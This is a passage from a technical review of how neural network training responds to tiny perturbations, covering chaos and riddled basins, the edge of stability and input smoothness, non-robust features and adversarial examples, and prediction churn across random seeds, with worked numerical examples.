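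Tuci and colleagues therefore tested whether the dimension predicts which networks generalize better. They trained a small digit classifier with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found that the dimension was more closely related to the generalization gap than the other measures they tried. The largest stretching factor alone was only weakly related to the gap, and with the opposite sign. This suggests that one unstable direction is a poor predictor of how well a network will do on new cases.

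In their largest test, they trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. With AdamW, a common training method for language models, networks with higher sharpness tended to have a smaller gap, while most versions of the dimension again rose with the gap.

This is only indirect evidence about language-model pretraining. It concerns which networks generalize, rather than whether they train at the edge of stability, where the sharpness settles near 2/η. AdamW also rescales each parameter's step, so 2/η is not the right limit for the ordinary sharpness. And engineers usually change the learning rate during pretraining, which moves the limit. Tuci and colleagues cite a result for stochastic gradient descent in which the sharpness measured on individual random batches, then averaged, stays near 2/η. But results from a model with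 a hundred million parameters and a small text collection can't settle what happens in a run with thousands of times more parameters and text.

### The butterfly effect

Kwok and colleagues compared pairs of runs under conditions closer to ordinary practice. Their main network was ResNet-20, an image classifier with about a million weights, which they trained on small photographs for about 25,000 steps with random batches. Their procedure, which they call "spawn and perturb", has four steps:

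1. Train a network up to some moment t.
2. Copy it and change the copy slightly.
3. Train both to the end with the same batches in the same order, the same random alterations to the images, and fully repeatable arithmetic.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks ended exactly the same, so any difference at the end comes from how training treats that change. Earlier experiments gave the two copies different batches after the split, which kept disturbing them and made it hard to tell which moment mattered.

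The change was either random noise in all directions or an extra gradient step from a fresh batch. Kwok and colleagues scaled it relative to the size of the network's random starting weights, so a 1% change means the same thing in different networks.

Because distant networks can compute the same function, they measured not only the distance between the parameters but also the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between the two networks:

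barrier = largest value of L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′), for α between 0 and 1

In the double well, the line from −1 to +1 passes over the hump at 0, which gives a barrier of 0.25. The barrier is only about 0.002 between the two runs of the two-weight network f(x) = abx that ended 0.84 apart in the same valley. A high barrier suggests that two networks lie in separate low-loss regions, and a barrier of zero suggests that they share one.

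In ResNet-20, a 0.01% change at the very start of training reliably produced a high barrier. Kwok and colleagues then changed fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single weight was enough. That disturbance is smaller than the noise from ordinary computer hardware.

The effect depended strongly on timing. The same changes produced much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps). Halfway through, only very large changes, of about 10%, produced a barrier. Early changes were disruptive in every direction, while later the extra gradient step was more disruptive than random noise of the same size.

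Swapped hidden units could explain the barriers, so Kwok and colleagues used an algorithm that reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. This didn't lower the barriers. The algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best order, but it does lower barriers between networks that start from unrelated random weights, so it would probably have helped here if swapped units were the cause. The networks also represented the same images differently in their last layers, and the difference was larger when the barrier was higher. The runs had very likely learned different functions, although the networks in these experiments all had test accuracies between 88% and 90%.

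Some settings made training steadier. A slower increase of the learning rate at the beginning lowered the barriers, and so did a shallower and wider network. Combining the two helped more than either did alone, but a change at the very start still produced a barrier. (The effects of batch size and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, are unclear. The main text of the paper reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less so, while the appendix reports the opposite for both.)

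Networks that had already been trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger image classifier, ResNet-50, on photographs in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a new task with 10 classes. After full pretraining, changes of up to 1% at the start of fine-tuning left barriers that rounded to 0.00.

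More pretraining brought more stability in these image classifiers, but in language models it sometimes brought less. Kwok and colleagues took copies of MultiBERT, a reproduction of the 2018 language model BERT, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of the tasks, the copy with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. Fine-tuning OLMo, a model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems also became less stable in some cases after longer pretraining, which went up to 3 trillion tokens.

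Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained model may have fitted its original data so closely that it becomes brittle when the task changes. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs, but the results are enough to reject the idea that pretraining always makes later training more stable.

### Why the separation isn't exponential

Kwok and colleagues expected the distance between runs to grow exponentially, as tiny gaps do in a chaotic system. In ResNet-20, neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training. Several differences between the experiments can explain why this result appears to contradict the positive exponents in the smaller networks.

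Exponential growth has to stop when the gap becomes as large as the region in which the runs move. With an exponent of 0.33, a gap grows from 10⁻⁸ to 1 in about 56 steps, which is 0.2% of a run of 25,000 steps. This phase would be almost invisible on a graph of the whole run, and the slower growth afterwards would dominate. In the ResNet-20 results, changes of very different sizes led to nearly the same curve of distance over time, which supports this explanation. If the gaps were still growing exponentially at the same rate, a change ten times larger would still produce a gap ten times larger.

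The learning rates differ too. Danovski and colleagues found no exponential growth at a rate of 0.01, and the exponents near 0.33 and 0.68 come from large, constant rates that are unusual in practice. Kwok and colleagues used a rate that rose to 0.1 over the first 2% of training and then fell steadily, so no single exponent describes the whole run. Learning rates aren't directly comparable between networks, because their effect depends on the curvature.

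Two runs can stay apart without a positive long-run exponent. The two runs in the double well that started on either side of the hump finished 2 apart. But once each had settled in its own well, small gaps around it shrank by 20% per step, so its long-run exponent is ln 0.8, or about −0.22. A network could behave the same way if it passed through an unstable region early and then settled down. The sharp fall in sensitivity after the first 125 steps is consistent with that.

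### Riddled basins

In the double well, the outcome is easy to predict unless the starting weight is very close to zero. Real networks may be much less predictable. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that the basins of attraction of real networks are riddled, which means that every starting point in a basin has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome.

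Their simplest example is a network with four weights and two hidden units, trained on eight random data points. If the two units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The networks with identical units therefore form a plane, and training that is exactly on this plane can't leave it. The networks whose units have opposite weights form a second plane. Most random starting points lead to one of the two planes, though at large learning rates the weights grow without bound in some runs.

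Ly and Gong used a learning rate of 2.5, at which training moves chaotically within the first plane. They measured Lyapunov exponents of 0.156 and 0.026 along the plane, and of −0.065 and −0.205 in the directions leading away from it. The two negative values mean that the plane attracts nearby runs on average, but the weaker attraction turned into repulsion in 25.3% of 32-step stretches and 0.8% of 512-step stretches. A run that meets a long repelling stretch can leave the neighbourhood of the plane and end up somewhere else. The chaotic motion brings such stretches everywhere along the plane, so starting points that escape are mixed at every scale with starting points that don't.

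The uncertainty exponent measures how fine this mixture is. Let f(ε) be the probability that two starting points a distance ε apart lead to different outcomes. For small ε, it follows a power law:

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

In the double well with a small learning rate, φ = 1. If a starting point is picked at random between −1 and 1 and a second point is 0.01 away, the chance that they lie on opposite sides of the hump is about 0.5%, and halving the distance halves the chance. In the four-weight network, φ was 0.0126. Halving the uncertainty there would require reducing ε by a factor of 2^(1/0.0126), or nearly 10²⁴, but the usual 64-bit format stores only about 16 significant digits. Ten more digits of precision would reduce the uncertainty by only about a quarter.

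The learning rate of 2.5 partly explains the riddling. As Ly and Gong raised the rate from low values, the four-weight network went from no riddling to partial and then full riddling. At still higher rates, the riddling was only temporary. Even at 2.5, a run inside the plane suddenly diverged to infinity after about 94,000 steps, so the chaotic motion may be very long-lasting but not permanent.

Evidence from a deeper network, VGG-12, is more relevant to practice. This is the digit classifier that Ly and Gong also used for their one-bit changes, with half of its labels random. They trained it from a 255 by 255 grid of starting points in one small slice of the parameter space, with a learning rate of 0.1 and the same batches in the same order every time. The runs reached 1,772 different outcomes, and Ly and Gong distinguished these by the units in the last hidden layer that had shrunk to zero.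 They measured an uncertainty exponent of 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of ε. The result was the same on a processor with fully repeatable arithmetic, so accumulated rounding noise can't be the cause.

Riddling would produce a flat curve at every measurable scale, but so could other processes. A chaotic phase of 200 steps with an exponent of 0.33 would enlarge a gap by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁸. Runs could then settle into ordinary basins whose boundaries are still too finely folded for any computer to resolve. For an engineer the two cases are the same, because better precision doesn't make the outcome repeatable in either. The difference matters for Ly and Gong's stronger claim that no algorithm can decide which network training will produce, which requires true riddling and training without a time limit. When training has a fixed number of steps on a real computer, running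 it always determines the result.

Riddling would also explain an earlier experiment. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount a computer can represent. According to Ly and Gong, this produced about as much variation between trained networks as several ordinary sources of randomness combined. If the uncertainty hardly depends on ε, a one-bit change should matter about as much as a large one.

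Test performance nevertheless stayed close to the best value across runs, and the learning rate at which Ly and Gong found riddling also gave the best average performance and the fastest training. They conjecture that there is a trade-off between good performance and reproducibility. Their evidence comes from one network on one task, which is unusual because its random labels force the network to memorise half its data.

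### Where training contracts

The first step of the argument holds for training from random weights at ordinary or large learning rates. Changing a single weight can send ResNet-20 to a different low-loss region, and no choice of metric could make such training contractive.

Late training is harder to classify. When Danovski and colleagues disturbed the iris network after 4,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the gaps mostly stayed the same or shrank slowly. Many fell sharply at first and then hardly at all. One would expect this from a loss with a few steep directions, where differences vanish quickly, and many nearly flat ones, where they persist. Such training is close to semi-contractive, but a few gaps grew, so even this weaker property didn't hold everywhere.

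Two copies of a network can share a low-loss region even as their parameters move apart. This happened during fine-tuning of the pretrained ResNet-50, where the barriers were zero. A change of 0.001% at the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4, and a change a thousand times larger led to 40.4. Both gaps grew from small initial values to almost the same size, even though the two copies saw the same batches, whereas contraction would have shrunk them. Kwok and colleagues found similar distances when they made the change 10% of the way through fine-tuning.

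Contraction is still clearest where theory can guarantee it, as in linear models with a penalty on large weights, or the training predictions of extremely wide networks. The second case may partly explain why the wide, shallow network in Kwok and colleagues' experiments was more stable, as they suggest. For large language models, the experiments cover only fine-tuning. In none of them did researchers make a tiny change at the start of pretraining and follow both copies to the end, which would require doing the whole run twice.

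## Whether unstable training makes a network sensitive to its inputs

Training from random weights often isn't contractive, so the three-step argument depends on its second step, that non-contractive training produces networks with high input sensitivity. Two small examples show that neither property implies the other. In larger networks the two are mathematically linked, but the relationship can be the opposite of what the argument needs, because the large learning rates that make training less contractive can also favour smoother networks, which are less sensitive to their inputs.

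### Two counterexamples

The first network has one trainable parameter θ and computes

f(x) = θ tanh(1000x)

Suppose a network outputs θ tanh(1000x), and training adjusts only θ. The factor of 1,000 squeezes almost all of tanh's rise from −1 to 1 into a narrow strip around x = 0. The training examples are x = −1 with correct answer −1 and x = 1 with correct answer 1. The network's outputs there are practically −θ and θ, so half the mean squared error is ½(θ − 1)². This loss has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so gradient flow contracts at rate 1 and every run converges to θ = 1. Yet the trained network's output rises from about −0.96 to 0.96 as x moves from −0.002 to 0.002.

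The earlier network f(x) = wx with answers near 1,000 was steep because its training data required a large weight. Here f(x) = x, with a slope of 1, would fit the data just as well. This network is steep because the engineer built the number 1,000 into it, and training never changes that number.

The second network takes two inputs and again has one parameter:

f(x₁, x₂) = θ²x₁ + θx₂

The network's only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. Its output there is θ², so the squared error is (θ² − 1)², which is the double well multiplied by a constant. A run that starts at θ = 0.001 ends at θ = 1, where the network computes x₁ + x₂, and a run that starts at θ = −0.001 ends at θ = −1, where it computes x₁ − x₂. Both trained networks have gentle slopes, since an input change of length 0.01 changes either output by at most about 0.014. But for the input (0, 1), the first network outputs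 1 and the second outputs −1.

Step 2 therefore isn't logically necessary, but it could still describe a tendency in real networks if their structure links the two sensitivities.

### The link through the first layer

The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, and the later layers depend on x only through the product W₁x. A small change to x can therefore have the same effect as a small change to W₁. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use this fact to relate the network's slope with respect to its weights to its slope with respect to its input.

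Let g be the list of slopes of the output with respect to the entries of W₁x. By the chain rule, the slopes with respect to the input are W₁ᵀg, and the slopes with respect to W₁ form the table gxᵀ. The first is no longer than ‖W₁‖ × |g|, where ‖W₁‖ is the norm of W₁, and the second has length |g| × |x|. Combining them gives

|∇ₓf| ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x|) × |∇_W f|

The left side is the length of the input gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with the input. On the right, ∇_W f is the parameter gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to all the parameters. (Gradient descent follows a different gradient, that of the loss.)

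The next step connects the parameter gradient to sharpness. Suppose that the loss is half the mean squared error and that the network fits all n training examples exactly. Let a_i be the parameter gradient at example i. The second derivative of the loss on one example has two parts, a_i a_iᵀ and a term proportional to the error. The error is zero, so only the first part remains, and the Hessian is

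H = (1/n) (a₁a₁ᵀ + … + a_n a_nᵀ)

None of these terms can make the curvature negative, so the curvature in the direction of a_i is at least |a_i|²/n. Gradient descent is stable at a minimum only if the sharpness is at most 2/η. So |a_i|² can't exceed 2n/η, and

|∇ₓf(x_i)| ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x_i|) × √(2n/η)

A larger learning rate η makes the right side smaller. A network with one hidden unit shows how this works:

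f(x) = v × max(wx − b, 0)

The activation function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the only training example is x = 1, with correct answer 1. All three sets of parameters in the table fit it exactly.

| v | w | b | Sharpness | Slope at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

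With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on sharpness is 20, so gradient descent can't settle at the solution with v = 10. A rate of 0.005 raises the limit to 400 and makes that steep solution stable. But the solution with w = 10 is equally steep and is stable at both rates, because its steepness comes from a large first-layer weight.

The bound is therefore useful only if ‖W₁‖ stays moderate. Ma and Ying argue that it usually does, because gradient descent roughly preserves a balance between the weights of neighbouring layers, as it preserved a² − b² in the two-weight network. In a network they trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the norm rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and was only 2.27 after 50,000.

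### Why random batches tighten the bound

The simple bound loosens as the training set grows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the factor √(2n/η) is about 4.5 for one example and 1,000 for 50,000 examples. This growth reflects the possibility that the network is very steep at every training example and still has low sharpness. That could happen if every example's parameter gradient were at right angles to all the others. The Hessian would then average each steep example with n − 1 others that contribute nothing in its direction.

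Stochastic gradient descent removes much of this protection. Suppose each step uses one random example and the parameters have drifted slightly away from the minimum along a_i. Steps on the other examples don't change the drift, while a step on example i multiplies it by 1 − η|a_i|². If |a_i|² is greater than 2/η, the drift grows each time that example comes up. The limit in this simple case therefore doesn't depend on n.

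For the general case, Ma and Ying define stability of order k, which requires the average of the k-th power of the drift to stay bounded. Higher powers give more weight to rare, large excursions. The resulting bound on each entry of a parameter gradient contains the factor n^(1/(2k)), where n is the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, this factor is about 224 for k = 1, 15 for k = 2 and 3 for k = 5. Their bound on the whole input gradient also contains the number of parameters, raised to the same power. For k above 1, this bound is tighter when the learning rate is larger or the batches are smaller.

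The improved bounds assume stability of order 2, which is a demanding condition. Suppose half of the steps multiply the drift by 1.5 and the other half multiply it by 0.5. Over a typical pair of steps, the drift shrinks by a quarter, but its average square grows by 25% per step because a few runs happen to drift very far. Most runs would settle at such a minimum, yet the bounds wouldn't cover it because it lacks stability of order 2.

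### Larger learning rates and smoother networks

Ma and Ying checked the link in the FashionMNIST network and in a VGG-11 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the typical lengths of the parameter gradient and the input gradient at the training examples, and found that the two were strongly correlated across trained networks. Larger learning rates and smaller batches made both lengths smaller.

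Training that is less contractive along the way can end with a smoother network, although one would expect the opposite from Step 2. Runs separate more readily at large learning rates, but the same instability prevents a run from settling at a sharp minimum. In the one-unit network, a learning rate of 0.1 drives runs away from the steep solution with v = 10 because small differences grow there.

The experiments cover two small networks, and the measurements are averages at the training examples, which can hide a few very steep places.

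### Where the guarantee runs out

The basic bound applies only at the training examples. In the tanh network, the slope is practically zero at x = −1 and x = 1, but 1,000 at x = 0. Ma and Ying extend their result to small neighbourhoods of the training examples by treating a change in x as an equivalent change in W₁. If the parameter gradient doesn't grow too much when the weights change slightly, then the input gradient doesn't grow too much when the input changes slightly. This limits how far an adversarial change can move the output near a training example. To bound the error on new cases, they must also assume that most new cases lie close to a training example, which is realistic only if the data lie near a surface with few dimensions.

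In high dimensions, the guarantee can be very weak. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units whose sharpness is at most 2/η. Each unit has a strength, the size of its incoming weights multiplied by the size of its outgoing weight. They prove that a weighted sum of these strengths is at most

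1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2L)

Here L is the training loss and R is the radius of a ball that contains the inputs. With a learning rate of 0.1 and zero loss, the limit is 9.5. The weighting depends on the training data. Because the loss is an average over all the examples, a unit counts more when more examples activate it. A unit that many examples activate must therefore have a gentle slope, while one that few examples activate can be very steep.

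If the data fill a ball of radius 1 evenly in d dimensions, a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre has a weighting of roughly (1 − t)^(d+2). For t = 0.5, this is 1/8 in one dimension and 1/4,096 in ten. Ignoring constant factors, a limit of 9.5 then allows a strength of 76 in one dimension and about 39,000 in ten. The weighting falls further towards the surface, where most of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies. In 100 dimensions, more than 99.99% of the volume is in the outer tenth of the radius.

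Liang and Qiao's group saw the effect when they trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. At a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness hovered near the limit of about 2.2. The units kept large weights, but each was active on at most about 10% of the examples, a pattern the researchers call neural shattering. The network fitted the noise, with a mean squared error of about 1.105. A second network, trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty on large weights, had an error of about 0.055. The paper labels these errors inconsistently, but they make sense as errors relative to the noiseless function. Because the second network also had the penalty, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate, but the first network shows that a network can meet the stability limit without becoming smooth.

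The strength of the guarantee depends on how the inputs are arranged, and real photographs don't fill a ball evenly. In *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) link a weaker guarantee to data in which flat cuts through the input space can easily isolate small groups of examples. If all the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest, so a network can devote a unit to each example, memorise the whole training set and still satisfy the stability limit.

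If the inputs lie in a collection of m-dimensional balls inside a much larger space, the bound on the generalisation gap depends on m instead of the number of pixels. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2m+4)), where n is the number of training examples. This is a large improvement in theory, but even for two-dimensional balls, halving the bound takes about 256 times as much data.

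### Which examples benefit

The stability limit also affects some training examples more than others. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to tell cars from lorries in 10,000 photographs, using all of them at every step. When the sharpness first reached 2/η, they copied the network and halved the copy's learning rate. This doubled the copy's sharpness limit, so it temporarily left the edge of stability while the original stayed there.

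They compared the two networks on four groups of 50 images: typical images, images near the boundary between the classes, images altered to lie far from their class average, and typical images with the wrong label. Staying at the edge sped up learning on the distant and mislabelled images but slowed it on the typical and borderline ones.

At the edge of stability, the parameters swing back and forth along the sharpest direction of the loss. Kwag and colleagues found that this mainly helps groups of examples whose gradients line up with that direction and don't fade during training. They had moved all the distant images along the same line, so those images' gradients reinforced one another. When they moved the images equally far in random directions, the advantage largely disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the usual loss for classifiers, and only the mislabelled images gained.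 With that loss, gradients fade once the network is confident.

The effect on input sensitivity appears to depend on the data. In a cat-and-dog task, the network at the edge resisted adversarial changes to borderline test images better than the copy did when borderline images dominated the sharpest direction, but the copy did better when distant images dominated. These robustness results come from one random seed and 50 test images, so they are only suggestive.

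### Predictive but fragile features

Networks can also be sensitive to their inputs because sensitivity helps them predict correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function F that computes a number from an input. If the correct answer y is +1 or −1, the feature is useful when

average of y × F(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

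A feature is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change to every input. A fragile, or "non-robust", feature is useful, but not after such changes.

For example, suppose that half of the 10,000 pixels in a bus photograph average 0.005 brighter than usual and the other half 0.005 darker, while lorry photographs have the opposite pattern. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.1, so nobody would see the pattern. But if we add up the deviations, reversing the sign for the second half, buses average 50 and lorries −50, with a typical variation of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10. Classifying by the sign of this total gives fewer than one error in a million. Yet changing every pixel by 0.01 can move a bus's total from 50 to −50.

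A model trained contractively would learn this pattern too. For example, a linear classifier with a small penalty on large weights trains contractively, and it would rely on the pattern because nothing in the data shows that the pattern is less reliable than wheels or windows.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They altered each training photograph very slightly so that a standard network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

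On CIFAR-10, guessing scores 10% and ordinary training gives 95.3%. The new networks scored 63.3% when the researchers chose the new classes at random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. In the second case, the visible content of the training pictures consistently pointed to the wrong answer, so the networks must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

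Input alterations designed to fool one network often fool others trained independently. This is some evidence against step 2, because if input sensitivity came mainly from the accidents of a training run, networks from different runs should be fooled by different alterations. The overlap suggests that their sensitivity has a common cause, such as the data.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports fragile features in medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) presents evidence that such features can mislead standard networks on unaltered photographs. It also mentions a 2023 argument that these features are useful only when networks learn from labels, which would make them partly a product of the training task. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, tends to remove fragile features. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*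 (2026) suggests that this happens because an attack that flips a fragile feature raises the loss, so a network does better in this kind of training without the feature.

### Wrong labels and missing data

Fitting wrong labels forces a network's output to change steeply between similar inputs. Suppose two nearly identical photographs of buses lie a distance of 0.1 apart, and one is mislabelled "lorry". If the network must output 1 for "bus" and −1 for "lorry", its output has to change by 2 over that distance, so its slope must be at least 20 somewhere between the photographs. This holds for any training method that fits both labels, contractive or not. The law of robustness relates the smoothness of such a fit to the number of parameters. Kwag and colleagues found that staying at the edge of stability sped up learning on mislabelled images, which suggests one way that training could make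 a network more sensitive to its inputs.

A network can remain sensitive to inputs that never vary in its training data. Many collections of handwritten digits have black borders, so the border pixels are always zero. Training therefore never changes the first-layer weights on those pixels, just as it never changed w₂ in the earlier two-weight linear model. If a user submits a scan with a slightly grey border, all these untrained weights affect the answer.

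The reasoning in step 2 works here. The random starting values remain and make the network needlessly sensitive, and a penalty on large weights would fix both the lack of contraction and the sensitivity. However, the penalty reduces sensitivity because it pulls the weights towards zero. A penalty that pulled every border weight towards 50 would be just as contractive but would make the network much steeper.

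### Separating the run from the data

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that fragile features might not explain every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate the examples that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", weaknesses of one trained network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more in the same way with different random seeds. They scored each successful attack by how far it moved the average prediction of the other four. A score near 1 means the attack changed this prediction as much as replacing the photograph with one from the new class would, while a score near 0 means the attack worked only on its target.

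The size of the permitted input change made a large difference. The table gives results for ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10, with input changes measured as a fraction of the full brightness range. It also includes networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even after the most damaging small change to them.

| Largest change per pixel | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1, standard training | Successful attacks scoring below 0.1, SAM |
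|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Under standard training, most successful attacks of the smallest size exploited weaknesses that the other four networks didn't share. Larger attacks mostly exploited fragile features. Only a small share of successful attacks at 8/255 exploited the unshared weaknesses, but those weaknesses could still have been present, because the attack follows the steepest route to a wrong answer and may miss them.

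SAM reduced the individual weaknesses and raised accuracy under the smallest attacks from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it didn't make the network's features less fragile. The average length of the change needed to manipulate them was 0.38 with both standard training and SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

This experiment comes closest, of those discussed here, to a direct test of step 2. Reducing sensitivity to parameter changes removed some of the input sensitivity that was specific to one run and left the shared part in place. But SAM targets the curvature of the loss, and Crawford and colleagues didn't measure whether it made training more contractive. Their method also assumes that networks trained from different seeds learn similar decision boundaries. If they don't, the average of four other networks would be a poor guide to which features the data contain.

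## Failures near decision boundaries and in rare cases

The third step of the argument is that input-sensitive networks fail unpredictably on borderline and rare cases. An ordinary test score doesn't reliably reveal this, because it can stay the same while many individual answers change. Two models that are each right on 95% of cases may make exactly the same mistakes, or they may make mistakes on entirely different cases and disagree on 10% of the total. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that the share of cases on which two models disagree, called churn, can't exceed the sum of their error rates.

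*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example with an old model that is 90% accurate and a new one that is 91% accurate. They may disagree on as few as 1% of cases or as many as 19%. If they disagree on 1%, switching to the new model corrects those answers and changes nothing else. If they disagree on 19%, switching corrects 10% of the answers but makes 9% wrong that were previously right.

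### Steady scores, unsteady answers

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, measured churn in RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it five times on each of 13 language tasks, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices in training. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.24 points across seeds, but pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions.

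The two runs were both right on 82.4% of the questions and both wrong on about 12.3%, so most mistakes occurred in both runs. If each run's mistakes had fallen on questions at random, only one run would have been right on about 25% of the questions, compared with the observed 5% or so.

Low agreement between runs can also have a cause unrelated to borderline cases. On one version of RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy was 69.6% and two runs agreed on only 71.8% of cases. But the standard deviation of accuracy was 18 points. Three runs near 85% and two near 47% would produce about that average and spread, so some runs may have failed to learn the task.

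More training doesn't necessarily bring runs into line. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for anywhere between 50 and 2,000 passes over the data. Performance varied between runs by a similar amount throughout, although its level differed by up to about 2 points. (Researchers also study this kind of disagreement under the names "predictive multiplicity" and "the Rashomon effect", as *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes.)

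The seed can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned small language models five times with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion parameters ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful than its base model, so the seed affected only the size of the increase.

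### A simple model of borderline cases

Suppose that two answers compete on some case, and that the lead of one over the other varies between training runs. Let the lead follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, where m is zero or positive. A run gives the less usual answer when its lead is below zero, which has probability

p = Φ(−m/s)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Two independent runs disagree when exactly one gives the less common answer, and this happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

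| Mean lead m | Chance that a run flips to the less usual answer | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 31% | 43% |
| s | 16% | 27% |
| 2s | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| 3s | 0.13% | 0.27% |

Under this model, average accuracy can stay steady across runs even though individual answers change. If 300 of a test's 3,000 questions have a mean lead of zero and the rest have leads too large to flip, two runs will disagree on about 150 questions, or 5%. But a run that gets some of the 300 wrong will probably get others right. If the flips are independent, the number of right answers among the 300 has a standard deviation of √(300 × ¼), or about 8.7, which is 0.29 percentage points of the whole test. Both the 5% disagreement and the 0.29-point standard deviation are close to what Zhou and colleagues measured on BoolQ.

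*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. Its proof relies on class-wise calibration, a property that groups of trained networks approximately have. For example, among photographs that 70% of runs label "bus", about 70% are buses. Whenever this property holds and the runs are not unanimous, their scores on a finite test must vary. The paper finds little variation in how well the runs would do on an unlimited supply of similar cases, although the language model BERT-Large was an exception. A linear model with a penalty on large weights varied very little between runs, as expected from contractive training.

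### When the margin gives a warning

An engineer with one trained network sees only one lead per case and doesn't know m or s. If s is about the same for every case, a small lead still means that retraining could easily flip the answer, and a lead of several times s means that it almost certainly won't. The engineer can't tell which way a borderline case will go after retraining, but can list the cases at risk and have a person check them.

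Rare cases break this method because s can be much larger for them. Compare a common type of photograph with m = 1 and s = 0.3 to a rare type with m = 0 and s = 5. Retraining flips the first about once in 2,300 runs and the second half the time. Yet in any one run, the rare photograph has an even chance of showing a lead larger than 3.4 in one direction or the other. Judged by its margin, it would often look safer than the common one. (In the earlier network with one parameter and two inputs, the output for the untrained input was 1 or −1 and never close to zero.)

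*Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) helps explain this. Churn comes from inputs that fall between two runs' decision boundaries. These boundaries can lie far apart where training examples are sparse, so an input between them can be far from both.

A second training run can expose some of these cases. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) uses eight chemistry datasets to compare two ways of predicting which answers will flip after retraining. The first is the entropy of a single model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. The second is disagreement with one extra model trained on a random resample of the data. Disagreement predicted the flips better on all eight datasets. This is evidence that a single model's confidence doesn't capture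 all of the risk of a flip, though the comparison doesn't establish that the missed flips were rare cases.

### Underspecification

A model can often get the right answers on its training data in several ways. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper exposed these differences with stress tests, which contain harder or less familiar cases than the usual test.

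For example, suppose that nearly all the buses in a collection of photographs are on city streets and nearly all the lorries are on motorways. A network could use the shape of the vehicle, the type of road, or both. Let its lead for "bus" be

lead = a × (evidence from shape) + (1 − a) × (evidence from road)

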